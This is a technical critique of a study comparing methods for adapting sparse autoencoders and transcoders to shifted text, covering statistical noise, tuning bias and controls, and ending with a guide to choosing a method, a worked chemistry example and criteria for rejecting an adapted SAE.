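Training on 100 million tokens would therefore have repeated the benchmark three to ten times, or far more if the prompts were shorter. One prompt that Lim and colleagues print begins "Question: What nationality was James", with no instructions before it. If they used only the 10,000 questions, at about 20 tokens each, the text would total about 200,000 tokens, and retraining would have repeated it about 500 times.

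Repetition could explain why retraining the GPT-2 transcoder on these prompts went so badly. But retraining reduced the cross-entropy change for the other three dictionaries on the same prompts, so the transcoder's poor result may just come from an unlucky training run.

### Tuning and chance

Lim and colleagues used a single random seed for the trained methods, citing limited computing power, and they report no error bars for the main results. Each score is an average over 1,000 prompts. If the comprehensiveness of single prompts had a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would have a standard error of 0.5 / √1,000 = 0.016, four times the difference between retraining and realignment on Pythia's web text (1.681 and 1.677). Training from another seed would add variation. Because all the methods can be scored on the same prompts, a paired comparison would remove some of the noise with almost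 no extra work.

An unexplained difference in the GPT-2 SAE's results on hallucination prompts adds to the uncertainty. An earlier version of the paper gives 0.0017 at rank 639, compared with 0.0049 at rank 640. These ranks should produce nearly the same decoder, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as a different sample of activations. A gap of 0.003 between two methods could arise for the same reason.

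It is also unclear whether Lim and colleagues took the absolute value of the cross-entropy change before or after averaging. If they averaged first, opposite errors would cancel, so a method that raises the loss by 0.3 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.3 on another would get a perfect score of zero. Searching over many settings would then favour those where the errors happen to cancel.

Such cancellation might explain why realignment's results vary irregularly with sample size. On the hallucination prompts, realignment of the GPT-2 transcoder would have come second to fine-tuning (0.0121 compared with 0.0105) if it had used 4,096 activations instead of 2,048.

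The tuning also favoured realignment. Lim and colleagues chose the realignment settings using the same two measures that decided the ranking, though on separate prompts. Retraining kept the original settings and minimised squared error, so it was not similarly tuned to those measures. Saving several versions during each training run and using those measures to choose among them would make the comparison fairer.

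### What the comparison leaves out

The main results cover only the new text, so they don't measure forgetting, which is the greatest drawback of full fine-tuning and also affects realignment. Nor do they reflect boosting's advantage of leaving performance on general text almost unchanged. A user who will apply the SAE to both old and new text can't rely on this ranking.

The losses were also small, with the largest cross-entropy change for any unadapted dictionary being 0.0652, for Llama. When Koriagin and colleagues boosted their Qwen SAE on Russian, the model's loss with the SAE in place fell by 2.656, about 40 times as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lim and colleagues measured only the last token of each prompt. Even so, the Qwen SAE clearly did much worse on Russian than any dictionary in the head-to-head test did on its new text.

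Realignment keeps the old encoder, so it can't supply features that the encoder never learned. It could easily be the best method for small losses but work poorly on Russian. Lim and colleagues didn't test it on another language.

### The control on training text

On the main score, some of the dictionaries did no worse on shifted text. The Pythia transcoder, for example, scored higher on all three kinds of shifted text than on held-out training text. Raising its score further may be useful, but it wouldn't reverse a loss caused by the shift.

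Lim and colleagues ran a control on held-out training text, which helps to distinguish repair of the damage caused by the shift from general improvement. Realignment raised comprehensiveness there too, and the next table compares these increases with those on shifted text.

| Increase in comprehensiveness from realignment | Training text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
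|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.098 | 0.477 | 0.593 | 0.226 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 0.074 | 0.263 | 0.824 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-1.4B SAE | 0.070 | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.460 |

In all nine comparisons, the increase was 2 to 11 times as large on shifted text as on unshifted text. If realignment gives the same improvement on any text, that improvement accounts for 9% to 50% of each increase on shifted text.

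The cross-entropy results support realignment more clearly. Realignment changed this measure by at most 0.0005 on training text for any of the four dictionaries, but it reduced the GPT-2 SAE's cross-entropy change by 0.0052 to 0.0389 on shifted text. For GPT-2, realignment therefore seems to correct something specific to the new text. The evidence for the Pythia SAE is weaker, since its cross-entropy change was 0.0246 on training text and at most 0.0252 on any shifted text.

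Lim and colleagues attribute the increase on training text to the slightly different geometry of any 2,000 samples. But the adaptation samples and the test prompts are different, so they don't share each other's chance peculiarities, and fitting those of one should slightly harm the result on the other. The explanation works only if the held-out text as a whole differs from the rest of the collection. Alternatively, computing a new decoder might raise comprehensiveness whatever the text. A simple test would be to realign the dictionary to training text and score it on shifted text. If comprehensiveness rises as much as it does after realignment to the shifted text, the increase doesn't depend on fitting the shifted text's geometry.

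### Choosing a method

A sensible choice depends on how much text the user has and whether the old features and labels must survive.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Only one or two known concepts matter | Search the existing dictionary again for better features |
| Only a few thousand tokens, or the same features must stay active on the same tokens | Realign the decoder, and keep the old one for old text |
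| A few pages of new text and access to a large general collection | Retrieve similar passages, then fine-tune on them |
| Millions of tokens, and the SAE will be used only on the new text | Fine-tune, then check the labels again |
| At least 200 million tokens, and the SAE must still work on general text | Boost |
| Hundreds of millions of tokens, and nobody needs the old labels | Retrain, and compare the result with fine-tuning |

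Computing power alone rarely determines which strategy to choose. Realignment takes seconds, so a user can try it first, even if they expect to need boosting. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens also takes little computing power for small models. Boosting and retraining on 100 million tokens took Lim and colleagues about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and 4 hours for Pythia on one graphics card, and the time grows with the size of the language model.

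The kind of shift matters mostly because it suggests what is wrong. Text in another language or on a technical subject is likely to need new features, so boosting and fine-tuning are the strongest candidates. Later web text may need no adaptation. If it does, the user should first check that the language model knows about the events the text describes.

Realignment is the best-supported method for a fixed collection of unusual prompts, and such collections are often too small for boosting. None of these methods defends against someone who can write new prompts in response to the SAE, so a user who expects such attacks should also monitor the model in some other way.

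Tilted training and training on the model's own text are harder to recommend for adaptation. Both are ways to train a better general SAE in advance, and neither reliably improved the two measures in this comparison. They may still suit a user who has no new text yet.

### A worked case with chemistry papers

Suppose a user has 300 million tokens of chemistry papers and a Qwen-2.5-7B SAE trained on web pages. They want to label the features that are active on the papers, but they also use the SAE on general text and have already labelled many of its features.

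They first set aside whole papers for testing, so that no document appears in both the training and test sets. They then measure the unadapted SAE on these papers and on held-out web text. If they get the same explained variance as Koriagin and colleagues, 0.719 on web text and 0.571 on chemistry, the shift has reduced it by 0.148. They should also repeat the calculation without the dominant direction and check the cross-entropy change.

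The cheapest next step is realignment. It takes a few thousand activations and shows how much a new decoder can achieve with the old encoder. The result is easiest to judge as a share of the loss:

repaired share = (score after adaptation − score before) / (score on training text − score before)

Both "before" and "after" refer to the chemistry papers. If realignment raised explained variance to 0.70, the repaired share would be 0.129 / 0.148 = 87%, and the user might stop there. If it reached only 0.62, the share would be 33%. Most of the loss would remain, which would suggest the encoder is activating the wrong features or the dictionary lacks the right ones. Realignment may do better with another sample or rank, so the user should try several before giving up on it.

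If the result is 0.62, boosting is the natural choice, because the user has more than 200 million tokens and wants to keep the old features. The residual SAE of Koriagin and colleagues raised explained variance on chemistry to 0.716, a repaired share of 98%, though it was trained on 1 billion tokens. On the hardware Lim and colleagues used, training on 200 million tokens would take about 8 hours for Pythia-1.4B. Qwen has about five times as many parameters, so a run might take around 40 hours.

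The user could also add new features directly to the old dictionary, which did slightly better than boosting on chemistry but slightly reduced performance on general text. Full fine-tuning did much better on chemistry, but it caused forgetting, so it would suit this user only if they kept a copy of the old SAE for general text and labelled the fine-tuned one separately.

### Results that should lead to rejection

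Before relying on the boosted SAE, the user should decide which results would make them reject it. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but these are reasonable ones for the chemistry case:

1. **The gain is within the noise.** The user should redraw whole papers at random many times and reject the adaptation if the improvement in explained variance or cross-entropy change often disappears. Papers from a publisher that didn't appear in the training data are a harder and more useful test.

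2. **A control without chemistry does as well.** Extra features can help on any text. On UN debates, boosting raised explained variance by 0.081 although the shift had cost only 0.026, a repaired share of over 300%. Most of that gain went beyond repairing the shift. To measure the general benefit, the user can train a second residual SAE of the same size on web text and test it on the chemistry papers. If it does about as well as the one trained on chemistry, the new features aren't specific to the subject.

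3. **General text gets worse.** The chemistry features of Koriagin and colleagues barely changed explained variance or L0 on general text. A fall in explained variance of more than 0.01, or several extra features per token, suggests that the residual SAE needs more training.

4. **Random directions do as well.** In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with randomly chosen decoder directions did only modestly worse than fully trained ones when their reconstructions replaced the model's activations. The user can train a residual SAE with its decoder fixed at random directions. If this performs as well as the real one, the reconstruction scores give no reason to believe that the learned features mean anything.

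5. **The labels don't fit.** The chemistry features of Koriagin and colleagues had an average detection score of 0.75, but with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a fifth of the features scored below 0.6, not far above guessing. The user should therefore reject labels one at a time instead of relying on the average, and do the same for old features that are active on the papers.

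6. **The important features don't come back.** If the user plans to rely on a particular new feature, such as one for thermal stability, they should train the residual SAE again from a different random start. A feature that appears only once may still describe something real, but it needs direct evidence, such as removing it and checking that the model's predictions about thermal stability change.

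If the SAE fails the second or fourth check, the user could still use it to reduce reconstruction error, but they shouldn't present its new features as chemistry concepts that the model uses.
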